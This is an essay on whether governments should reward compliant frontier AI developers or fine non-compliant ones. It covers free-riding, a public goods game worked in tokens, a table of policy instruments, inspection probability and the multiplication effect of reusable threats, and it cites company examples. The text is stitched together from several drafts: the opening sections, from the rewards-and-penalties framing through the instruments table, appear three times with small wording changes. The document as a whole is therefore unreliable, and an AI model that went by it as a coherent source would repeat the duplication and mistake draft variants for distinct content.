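# Rewarding Safe AI Developers or Punishing Unsafe Ones

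## The choice between rewards and penalties

A government can encourage AI companies to take more care by offering rewards or threatening penalties. Rewards, such as subsidies, public contracts and protection from lawsuits, are benefits that a developer receives only if the government judges that it meets a safety standard. Penalties, such as fines, bans and the loss of a licence, are losses that the government imposes on a developer it judges to fall short. Many policies mix the two. Compliance means meeting the standard, whichever kind of incentive is used.

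The choice is hardest for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are rich enough to ignore a small fine or subsidy, and a mistake in one of their systems could hurt people far beyond their customers.

### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

Companies in most industries have selfish reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages, and regulators step in. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that these pressures are weaker for AI. Buyers can't inspect a large neural network, just as airline passengers can't inspect flight software. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. In one example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, somebody uses an AI system to make sexual images of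 a person without consent. This harms the victim, but the developer doesn't pay for it. And a company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so it gives too little weight to the worst outcomes in its plans.

The developer bears the costs of precaution. It pays for testing and research, releases later, and sometimes gives up a lucrative product, while some of the benefit goes to its rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that a company gains when its competitors improve their security but would rather not pay for the same improvements itself, which economists call free-riding. Public promises don't reliably overcome this problem. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), an essay by the law professor Yonathan Arbel that argues for rewards, OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to its safety team but later left the team with 1% to 2%.

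*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one version of the problem mathematically. A provider trains a language model and decides how much to invest in safety training. It then negotiates access fees with several competing firms, which can add more safety training before they sell to the public. Accidents cost those firms money, so a safer model is worth more to them, but the provider recovers only part of that value through its fees. It may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, so competition doesn't always reduce safety. However, the model covers only everyday failures, such as toxic output or bad advice, for which somebody in the supply chain bears the loss. It leaves out catastrophes.

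Competition looks worse when being first is worth a lot. A company that moves money from safety to speed improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same. They can all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues note that this requires the first mover to have at least a moderate advantage, and that late entrants often do well by learning from the leader. They add that drug companies are also eager to be first, but regulation and liability have mostly stopped them from racing to the bottom.

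Anthropic is one example of an AI company that may behave this way. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem" and makes some promises depend on rivals. For instance, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably capable model can contain catastrophic risk, it will delay its own model until it matches them. The policy also acknowledges that the feared situation, in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". A company has an obvious interest in describing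 a retreat as forced, so I would put little weight on Anthropic's account as a measure of competitive pressure.

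## The choice between rewards and penalties

A government that wants AI companies to take more care can offer rewards or threaten penalties. A reward, such as a subsidy, a public contract or protection from lawsuits, is a benefit that a developer receives only if the government judges that it meets a safety standard. A penalty, such as a fine, a ban or a revoked licence, is a loss that the government imposes on a developer it judges to fall short. In either case, meeting the standard is called compliance. Many policies use both rewards and penalties.

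The choice is hardest with frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are rich enough to ignore a small fine or subsidy, and a mistake in one of their systems could hurt people far beyond their customers.

### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

Companies in most industries have self-interested reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages, and regulators step in. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that these pressures may be too weak for AI. Buyers can't inspect a complex machine learning model, just as they can't inspect flight software. Much of the harm also falls on people who didn't buy the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate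 images of a person without consent. In such a case, the developer doesn't pay for the harm to the victim. And a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes when it makes plans.

The developer bears the costs of precaution. It pays for testing and research, releases later, and sometimes gives up a lucrative product. Some of the benefit goes to rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that a company gains when its competitors improve their security, but would rather not pay for the same improvements itself. Economists call this free-riding. Public promises don't reliably overcome it. In *Catalytic Regulation*, a law professor's case for rewards, Arbel (2026) writes that OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to its safety team and later left the team with 1% to 2%.

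*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically analyses a market in which a provider trains a language model and decides how much safety training to buy. The provider then bargains over access fees with several competing firms, which can add their own safety training before selling to the public. Accidents cost those firms money, so a safer model is worth more to them, but the provider recovers only part of that value through its fees. It may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, so competition doesn't always erode safety. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, where somebody in the supply chain bears the loss, but not catastrophes.

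Competition looks more dangerous when being first brings a large advantage. If one company moves money from safety to speed, it improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same. They can all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues say that this requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and that late entrants often do well by learning from the leader. They also point out that drug companies want to be first too, and suggest that regulation, liability and market forces have kept safety from declining in that industry.

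There is some evidence that at least one AI company behaves this way. In February 2026 the developer Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem" and makes some promises depend on rivals. For instance, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably capable model can contain catastrophic risk, it will delay its own model until it matches them. The policy also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". Because a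 company has an interest in describing a retreat as forced, this is weak evidence of how strong the pressure is, but it is better evidence that one large developer plans around what the others do.

Anthropic's chief executive also thinks that companies face some pressure to act responsibly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the race to the bottom "very real" but reports that when job candidates tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. The blog essay *Two Anthropics* objects that similar safety policies at several companies don't prove that one inspired the rest, since all of them faced the same regulatory pressure. This disagreement affects how strong an incentive needs to be. If concern for reputation already brings a developer close to complying, a modest incentive may be enough, but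 if the race dominates, the incentive has to compete with the value of winning.

### Free-riding in numbers

Economists study free-riding with the public goods game, an experiment in which each player gains by keeping money although the group earns most if everyone contributes. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whoever contributed it. A player who contributes *g* tokens therefore earns

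20 − *g* + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four).

Contributing a token costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The group as a whole gets back 1.6. So each player does best by keeping everything, whatever the others do, and four players who all reason this way forgo a gain that was open to all of them. If each player either contributes all 20 tokens or keeps them, the earnings are:

| Who contributes | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
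|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – |
| Three of four | 24 | 44 |
| One of four | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody | – | 20 |

A player gains 12 tokens by free-riding in every case (44 instead of 32, or 20 instead of 8). An outside authority can remove this incentive by paying each contributor, or charging each free rider, a little more than 12 tokens. The two methods work equally well on a player who cares only about money. People in laboratory experiments are not motivated by money alone, however, and Fehr and Gächter found that contributions rose sharply once players could pay to punish one another.

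In the AI case, the tokens stand for money and time spent on precautions. The game differs from AI development in three ways that matter later. The experimenter sees every contribution exactly, while nobody sees a developer's precautions as clearly. The game has no prize for finishing first, which would raise the temptation above 12. Finally, everyone who benefits from the project is a player, whereas much of the stake in safe AI belongs to bystanders, so even developers who cooperated perfectly might take fewer precautions than the public would want.

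### The instruments

Governments have more than two policy options, which differ in who bears the cost and what officials must find out before using them.

| Instrument | Who pays | When it takes effect | What the government must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewards** | | | |
| Subsidy or tax credit | Taxpayers | When the developer spends the money or files its taxes | Whether the spending went on safety |
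| Procurement preference | The public buyer, through a higher price or narrower choice | When the government awards a contract | Whether the product or company meets the standard |
| Compute access (time on publicly funded computers) | Taxpayers, and other users who lose the time | Before or during development | Compliance, and what the developer runs on the machines |
| Liability relief | Injured people, who recover less | After harm, when a claim reaches court | Whether the developer followed the standard at the time |
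| **Penalties** | | | |
| Fine | The developer, and its customers if it raises prices | After the government finds a breach | The breach, with proof that survives an appeal |
| Ban on a model or use | The developer, and users who go without | Before release, or on withdrawal from the market | Danger before any harm, or harm already done |
| Loss of a licence | The developer and everyone who relies on its products | After a breach, though the threat works earlier | Continuing compliance with the licence |

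Experts disagree about whether regulators should act before AI causes harm or afterwards. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) compare bans in advance, withdrawal from the market and liability for harm. They argue that each can in principle align a company's interests with society's, and that which works best depends on what the regulator knows at the time. They read the economic theory as favouring liability when a technology's benefits and harms are both uncertain, and would keep advance restrictions for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. Askell and colleagues give a reason to worry about waiting for harm to occur, which is that nobody can collect damages after a sufficiently large catastrophe. Both arguments seem right for the cases they address, so the choice depends on how much of the risk from frontier AI is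 of the kind that a company could survive and pay for.

Liability relief doesn't appear as a cost in a government's budget because victims bear the losses instead. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), a modelling paper on the drug industry, suggests rewards that need no direct public money, such as priority review vouchers, which entitle a company to a faster decision from the regulator. These vouchers work only where companies must wait for approval, so a government that doesn't review AI models can't offer them to AI developers. The paper also warns that if safety testing becomes too burdensome, AI companies may skip it and treat fines as an ordinary operating expense.

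### The baseline problem

Whether something is a reward or a penalty depends on what the developer would otherwise have had. A company that has never sold to the government sees a contract as a reward for compliance, while one that has sold to it for years and hired people expecting the contract to be renewed sees losing it as a penalty.

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War shows how much such a loss can matter. Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions on military use, and according to *Two Anthropics*, there followed a fight over government contracts and then a court case. Arbel cites the episode as proof that federal purchasing matters even to market leaders, and counts purchasing among the positive incentives. But here the government used its purchasing power as a threat, against a company that was keeping to its own safety limits.

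## The choice between rewards and penalties

A government can encourage AI companies to take more care by offering rewards or threatening penalties. A reward is a benefit, such as a subsidy, public contract or protection from lawsuits, that a developer receives only if the government judges that it meets a safety standard. A penalty is a loss, such as a fine, ban or revoked licence, that the government imposes on a developer it judges to fall short of the standard. Many policies combine the two. Compliance means meeting the standard, whether the government uses rewards or penalties.

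The choice is hardest for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are rich enough to ignore a small fine or do without a small subsidy, and a mistake in one of their systems could hurt many people besides their customers.

### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

Companies in most industries have selfish reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages, and regulators step in. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that these pressures may be too weak for AI. Buyers can't inspect a complex machine learning model, just as they can't inspect flight software. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought anything. When somebody uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, an example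 from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the victim suffers harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. And a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes in its plans.

The developer bears the costs of precaution. It pays for testing and research, releases later, and sometimes gives up a lucrative product. Some of the benefit goes to rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that a company gains when its competitors improve their security but would rather not pay for the same improvements itself, which economists call free-riding. Public promises don't reliably stop developers from underspending on safety. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), a law professor's case for rewards, OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to its safety team and later left the team with 1% to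 2%.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one version of the problem mathematically. A provider trains a language model and decides how much to invest in safety training. It then bargains over access fees with several competing firms, which can add their own safety training before they sell to the public. Accidents cost those firms money, so a safer model is worth more to them. The provider recovers only part of that value through its fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, so competition doesn't always erode safety. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, where somebody in the supply chain bears the loss, but it leaves out catastrophes.

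Competition looks worse for safety when being first is worth a lot. A company that moves money from safety to speed improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same. They can all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues say that this requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and that late entrants often do well by learning from the leader. They also point out that drug companies want to be first, and suggest that regulation, liability and market forces have kept safety from declining in that industry.

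A policy change at Anthropic offers some evidence that AI developers behave this way. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem" and makes some promises depend on rivals. For instance, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably capable model can contain catastrophic risk, it will delay its own model until it matches them. The same document concedes that a situation in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones set the pace "has not yet arisen". A company has an obvious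 interest in describing a retreat as forced, so this is weak evidence of how strong the pressure is, but it is better evidence that one large developer plans around what the others do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls the race to the bottom "very real" but also describes a pressure toward safety (Amodei, 2026). He reports that when job candidates tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. The blog essay *Two Anthropics* objects that similar safety policies at several companies don't prove that one inspired the rest, since shared regulatory pressure could also explain the similarity. A modest incentive may be enough to make a developer comply if reputation already pushes it strongly toward safety, but if the race is the stronger influence, the incentive has to compete with the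 value of winning.

### Free-riding in numbers

Economists study free-riding with the public goods game, an experiment in which each player gains by keeping money although the group earns most if everyone contributes. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whoever contributed it. A player who contributes *g* tokens therefore earns

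20 − *g* + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four).

Contributing a token costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The group as a whole gets back 1.6. So each player does best by keeping everything, whatever the others do, and four players who all reason this way forgo a gain that was open to all of them. If each player either contributes all 20 tokens or keeps them, the earnings are:

| Who contributes | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
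|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – |
| Three of four | 24 | 44 |
| One of four | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody | – | 20 |

A player always gains 12 tokens by switching from contributing to free-riding (44 instead of 32, or 20 instead of 8). An outside authority can remove that temptation by paying each contributor, or fining each free rider, slightly more than 12 tokens. Both methods work equally well on a player who cares only about money. Real people also care about other things, and Fehr and Gächter found that contributions rose sharply once players could pay to punish one another.

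In the case of AI, the tokens stand for money and time spent on precautions. The analogy is loose. An experimenter sees every contribution exactly, but nobody sees a developer's precautions that clearly. The game also lacks a prize for finishing first, and such a prize would raise the temptation above 12. Finally, everyone who benefits from the project in the game is a player, whereas much of the benefit of safe AI goes to bystanders, so even developers who cooperated perfectly might take fewer precautions than the public would want.

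### The instruments

The available instruments differ in who bears the cost and in what an official has to find out before using them.

| Instrument | Who pays | When it takes effect | What the government must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: subsidy or tax credit | Taxpayers | When the developer spends the money or files its taxes | Whether the spending went on safety |
| Reward: procurement preference | The public buyer, through a higher price or narrower choice | When the government awards a contract | Whether the product or company meets the standard |
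| Reward: compute access (time on publicly funded computers) | Taxpayers, and other users who lose the time | Before or during development | Compliance, and what the developer runs on the machines |
| Reward: liability relief | Injured people, who recover less | After harm, when a claim reaches court | Whether the developer followed the standard at the time |
| Penalty: fine | The developer, and its customers if it raises prices | After the government finds a breach | The breach, with proof that survives an appeal |
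| Penalty: ban on a model or use | The developer, and users who go without | Before release, or on withdrawal from the market | Danger before any harm, or harm already done |
| Penalty: loss of a licence | The developer and everyone who relies on its products | After a breach, though the threat works earlier | Continuing compliance with the licence |

Researchers disagree about whether regulators should act before or after harm occurs. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) compare bans in advance, withdrawal from the market and liability for harm. They argue that each can in principle bring a company's interests into line with society's, and that the best choice depends on what the regulator knows at the time. In their reading, economic theory favours liability when a technology's benefits and harms are both uncertain, and they would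 keep advance restrictions for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. Askell and colleagues give a reason to worry about relying on liability, because it does little about an accident so large that no company could pay for it. Both arguments seem right for the cases they address, so the choice depends mainly on how much of the risk from frontier AI comes from harms that a company could survive and pay for.

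Liability relief doesn't appear as a cost in a government's budget because victims bear that cost. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), a modelling paper on the drug industry, suggests rewards that need no direct public money, such as priority review vouchers, which entitle a company to a faster decision from the regulator. These vouchers work only where companies must wait for approval, so a government that doesn't review AI models can't offer them. The same paper warns that if safety testing becomes too burdensome, technology companies may skip it and treat fines as an ordinary operating expense.

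### The baseline problem

Whether something is a reward or a penalty depends on what the developer would otherwise have had. In the game, an authority could give every player 12 tokens at the start and take them back from free riders, or pay 12 tokens to contributors at the end. Players' final earnings are the same either way, but the first scheme looks like a fine and the second like a subsidy.

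Whether a public contract works as a reward or a penalty also depends on what the company already expects. A company that has never sold to the government experiences a contract as a reward for compliance, while one that has sold to it for years, and has hired people in expectation of renewal, experiences losing the contract as a penalty. Arbel lists priority in federal purchasing among the positive incentives, and cites a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as proof of how much federal purchasing matters even to market leaders. But according to *Two Anthropics*, the dispute arose because Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions on military use. By keeping a safety limit, the company risked losing business it could otherwise have expected.

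A workable convention is to set the baseline at what the company would have had if nobody had assessed its safety. Anything added to that is a reward, and anything taken away is a penalty. But the baseline changes over time. A developer that has claimed a tax credit for ten years will budget for it and will experience its removal as a tax. Competition makes the distinction even less clear, because a purchasing preference that wins a contract for one developer takes the sale from another.

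### Four costs

A scheme can secure compliance and still cost too much. The most visible cost is the money paid out, which with the numbers above is at least 48 tokens for a subsidy that buys full compliance and nothing for a fine that nobody incurs. A subsidy also goes to developers that would have complied anyway. Arbel responds that a tax credit for a rich company doesn't have to finance its safety work, only to change where the next team of engineers goes. Delay may raise the cost, since in the model in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?*, restoring compliance after an industry has nearly abandoned it takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it would have.

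Monitoring costs money under either approach, because fines don't deter developers if nobody checks for violations, and evidence submitted for a reward has to be verified. Rewards may make monitoring easier, since developers have a reason to volunteer evidence that could earn them a benefit and to hide evidence that could lead to a fine. According to Arbel, the most serious objection to research subsidies is that safety work is hard to distinguish from general capability work, since scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable.

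A scheme can also prevent useful work. In Tsoy's model a legal minimum raises safety investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Bryan and Teodoridis give the example of nuclear reactors. In the 1950s engineers were exploring dozens of designs, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and the industry settled on light water reactors, which even then were not considered the most promising for efficiency or safety. This can't be blamed on penalties alone, because the government was also subsidising research and liability insurance, and a subsidy tied to one approved method can narrow research just as a ban can.

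Finally, mistaken judgements cause harm. An inspector can raise a false alarm, judging a compliant developer unsafe, or commit a miss, judging a non-compliant developer safe. Suppose false alarms happen to one compliant developer in ten and misses to three non-compliant developers in ten. A fine of 12 tokens then costs non-compliant developers 8.4 tokens on average and compliant developers 1.2. Only the difference between these amounts deters non-compliance, and the mistakes reduce it from 12 to 7.2. Raising the fine to 20 restores the difference to 12, but compliant developers then lose 2 tokens on average despite having complied. Mistakes weaken rewards equally but hurt different people. A reward of 20 also restores the difference to 12, but non-compliant developers then collect 6 tokens on average, along with an official certificate of safety.

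Those error rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies have also given ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time they finish. An outside inspector will struggle to reach a clear verdict on a model if even its developer, with full access, can't reach one.

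### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models can show which incentives would make safe development worthwhile under stated assumptions, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly cautions that applying them to real developers depends on those assumptions. Experiments can show how people respond when researchers change one feature at a time. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), for example, varied punishment and reward independently and priced them equally. Records from other regulated industries show how companies with lawyers and shareholders responded to real fines and subsidies, though usually in markets with more than a handful of firms. AI laws and proposals up to December 2026 show what governments are willing to try, but most are too new for their effects to be clear. Research on measuring safety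 can show how often an inspector is likely to be wrong, and therefore how far any reward or penalty can be relied on.

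## What rewards and penalties cost the institution that uses them

A developer's cost of compliance is everything it gives up by meeting a safety standard, including the profit it loses by releasing later. Call this cost *k*, the reward for compliance *R* and the penalty for falling short *P*. If the government sees perfectly who has complied, a developer that complies earns *R* − *k*, and one that doesn't loses *P*. A developer that cares only about money therefore complies when

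*R* + *P* ≥ *k*.

The incentive depends only on the sum of the reward and the fine. In the public goods game, where *k* is 12, a government could offer a reward of 5 and threaten a fine of 7 instead of using either alone. *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) shows that this equivalence holds under a broad set of conditions. The main difference is who pays. Suppose compliance costs $90 million. A developer that faces a $100 million fine complies and ends up $90 million poorer. If the government offers $100 million instead, the developer also complies, but it ends up $10 million richer at the taxpayers' expense.

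Rewards are more expensive when the government doesn't know each developer's costs. If compliance costs three developers $30 million, $60 million and $90 million, a uniform reward has to be $90 million to persuade all three. The government then pays $270 million for precautions that cost $180 million. If it knew each developer's costs, it could tailor the rewards and save the difference. Tailoring fines would save nothing, because developers that comply don't pay them.

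Officials can't watch every developer all the time, so the chance of an inspection matters too. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated this as one of the public's choices: spending on police and courts helps determine how likely an offender is to be caught, and the public separately chooses how severe the punishment is. If the government inspects a developer with probability *q*, and pays or fines it only after an inspection, the condition becomes

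*q* × (*R* + *P*) ≥ *k*.

If *k* is $90 million and the chance of inspection is one in ten, the reward and penalty together must reach $900 million. Writing a larger fine into law costs less than hiring more inspectors, so the formula seems to favour rare inspections and very large fines.

Rare inspections work less well with rewards than with penalties. A government that promises $900 million to every compliant developer it inspects may expect to pay $90 million per developer, but it could owe more if it inspects several at once. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out that developers will discount the promise unless the budget covers the worst case. The government can solve this by drawing a fixed number of developers by lot. Rare inspections also make the incentive uncertain. Under a reward, developers that comply bear the risk, since they pay *k* for certain and collect *R* only if an inspector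 comes, while under a penalty the risk falls on developers that break the rule. A developer that dislikes risk will therefore respond more strongly to the penalty.

Some subsidies pay every developer, whether or not it is inspected, and take the money back from anyone caught breaking the rule, as a tax credit with audits does. This is expensive. If 20% of developers break the rule and the government inspects 10% at random, an ordinary reward goes to 8% of developers and a fine falls on 2%. With a repayable credit, 98% keep the money, including the 18% that broke the rule and escaped inspection. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest see one good reason to use the credit anyway, which is that the government recovers money by inspecting. Under an ordinary reward it saves money by not inspecting, so developers may doubt that it will inspect.

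### Reusing a threat

A government has to pay a reward every time a developer complies, but it only has to carry out a threat when the threat fails. *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) points out that this lets an authority use one penalty to control many people. In the paper's basic model, two agents each face a compliance cost of *C*. The authority needs 2*C* to persuade both with rewards, but only *C* with penalties, provided that both agents know whom it will check first. The first agent complies to avoid the whole penalty, so the authority can then use the same penalty to threaten the second. With *n* agents, one penalty can replace *n* rewards, and in the paper's extreme case a dictator controls the whole world with a single bullet.

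A regulator with enough lawyers for only one large case is in a similar position. Suppose complying would cost each of five developers 90 and losing the case would cost a developer 100. If the regulator announces the order in which it will investigate, each developer in turn prefers to comply, so the threat of a single loss of 100 leads the five to spend a total of 450 on precautions.

The effect disappears if the developers can coordinate. All five could refuse to comply, let the regulator sue one of them, and split the loss, so that each loses 20 instead of 90. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest prove more generally that if agents can agree on a common strategy and compensate one another, the total penalty needed is as large as the total reward would be. Coordination is easier for five companies than for millions of taxpayers. A government could forbid such agreements, although it probably wants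 the same companies to talk to each other about safety. A government can also cause the problem itself by dividing a fixed penalty equally among all violators. Universal violation then becomes a stable outcome even without an agreement, because each developer again expects to lose only 20.

The multiplication effect matters most when enforcement capacity is limited. A regulator that can cheaply fine all five developers at once doesn't need it, and a government can't use it if it visibly lacks the money for even one case.

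Reusable threats are also dangerous to the people who face them. In another of the 2005 examples, a criminal threatens to destroy a $100 painting unless the owner pays $90, then returns the next day with the same threat. The owner pays $180 in total to save a $100 painting. A reward can't be reused this way, because the payer no longer has the money. A developer that gives in to the threat of losing its licence can face the same threat with the next demand, which is one reason a company might prefer a government that binds itself with payments.

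### Limited assets and new entrants

Like damages, a fine can't exceed what a company owns, and a reward can't exceed what the government can raise. The limit on fines is unlikely to matter for frontier developers if the government fines them for skipping a precaution. If a precaution costs $1 billion and the chance of inspection is one in two, deterring a company from skipping it takes a $2 billion fine, which a very large company can pay.

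The limit matters much more if the government penalises a company only after harm occurs. Suppose the same $1 billion precaution lowers the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand, and the disaster would cost the world $10 trillion. The precaution is then worth $10 billion to the world. But a company with assets of $500 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only $500 million in expected damages, and it is rational for the company to skip it. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest note that combining rewards and penalties raises the maximum incentive to the combined wealth of both sides. A $500 million subsidy for taking the precaution would close the gap. However, a government that can observe the precaution well enough to subsidise it could instead fine companies that skip it. Limited assets are therefore a strong objection to relying on liability for catastrophes, but a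 weak objection to penalties in general.

The threat of paying for harm might not deter a company enough, even if it has unlimited assets. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a single developer that can release an algorithm to everyone, test it on a limited number of users, or hold it back. If the developer has to pay for all the harm it causes, and it agrees with society about the risks, it makes the decisions society would want. If it is more optimistic than society, it expects to pay less and releases the algorithm too readily. A developer that is certain nothing will go wrong ignores the threat altogether.

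The government could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. To correct for optimism, it would have to charge optimistic developers more, which would give them a reason to pretend to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator does better by requiring a test of a given size and then approving or withdrawing the algorithm, which achieves the best possible outcome in their model. This assumes that the regulator shares society's beliefs and that a release can be reversed, so the result has little bearing on a disaster during the test itself. But the point about optimism seems important for AI, because the people who found AI companies are presumably more hopeful about the technology than most. An incentive tied to a visible action, such as running a test, works even on a developer that thinks the test is pointless.

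Rewards have a different weakness: they can attract more companies. A reward larger than *k* makes the industry more profitable, so others may enter, while a penalty makes it less profitable and may drive some out. Suppose compliance reduces the risk from each developer from 3 units to 1. If five developers start complying, the total falls from 15 to 5. But if the reward attracts another eleven, the total rises to 16. The government has then spent money and slightly increased the risk, even though every developer complies.

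For this reason, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest report a rule of thumb from the economist Donald Wittman: reward activities that benefit outsiders and penalise activities that harm them. Frontier AI does both, so the rule gives little guidance on which to use. A subsidy that only covers safety work probably won't attract many entrants, because training a frontier model costs so much. Free computing power might, because the lack of it is much of what keeps them out. If a reward exceeds the cost of compliance by $10 million, for example, the government could cancel the surplus by charging $10 million for a licence to enter the market.

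Penalties can also drive out the wrong companies, or drive them abroad. *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2021) finds that, contrary to standard results, larger expected penalties may not produce more compliance, and rewards and penalties may affect incentives differently, when people can leave the regulated activity, enforcers make mistakes, and people differ in more than their cost of compliance. All three conditions hold for AI developers, so the simple inequality is better for showing how large an incentive must be than for predicting which developers will remain to respond to it.

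### Choosing the cheaper incentive

The cost of each method depends on how many developers already comply. Evolutionary game theorists study this with populations of players who copy one another. In the model in Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, a player compares its earnings with somebody else's and adopts the other's strategy with probability

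1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's earnings − own earnings))).

β measures how strongly players respond to money. When β is zero, they copy at random, and when it is high, they almost always copy whoever earns more.

An institution outside the population can add *t* to the earnings of each complier or subtract *t* from those of each non-complier. Adding *t* costs it *t*/*a* and subtracting *t* costs it *t*/*b*, where *a* and *b* are the efficiencies of reward and penalty. If *i* of the *N* players comply, rewarding all of them costs *t* × *i*/*a*, and penalising everyone else costs *t* × (*N* − *i*)/*b*. An institution that always picks the cheaper option pays

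*t* × the smaller of *i*/*a* and (*N* − *i*)/*b*.

For ten developers, the costs are:

| Compliers | Reward all compliers (*a* = 1) | Penalise all others (*b* = 1) | Cheaper option | Cheaper option if *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3*t* | 7*t* | Reward, 3*t* | Reward, 3*t* |
| 5 | 5*t* | 5*t* | Either, 5*t* | Penalty, 2.5*t* |
| 8 | 8*t* | 2*t* | Penalty, 2*t* | Penalty, *t* |
| 10 | 10*t* | 0 | Penalty, 0 | Penalty, 0 |

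The institution should change from rewards to penalties when the number of compliers passes *aN*/(*a* + *b*). That threshold is five out of ten if rewards and penalties are equally efficient, and between three and four if penalties are twice as efficient.

The incentive *t* has to be slightly larger than the compliance condition suggests. Duong and colleagues calculate how large it must be for the population to spend a given share of the time complying in the long run. It must equal the average earnings gap between non-compliers and compliers, plus a margin that shrinks as the population grows or β rises. With ten players, a gap of 12, a β of 1 and a target of 90%, *t* has to be about 12.2. If β is 0.1, players respond less to differences in earnings, so *t* has to be about 14.4.

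The rule depends heavily on *b*. The model assumes that the institution pays to impose a penalty, which is accurate for prison or an economic boycott. A fine brings in revenue, so the government pays only for inspection and litigation, and may even come out ahead. As *b* grows, the switching point falls towards zero and penalties become cheaper than rewards almost from the start. Starting with rewards therefore saves money only if penalties are expensive to apply. That could well be true of a long court battle with one of the richest companies in the world, but not of a routine fine for late filing.

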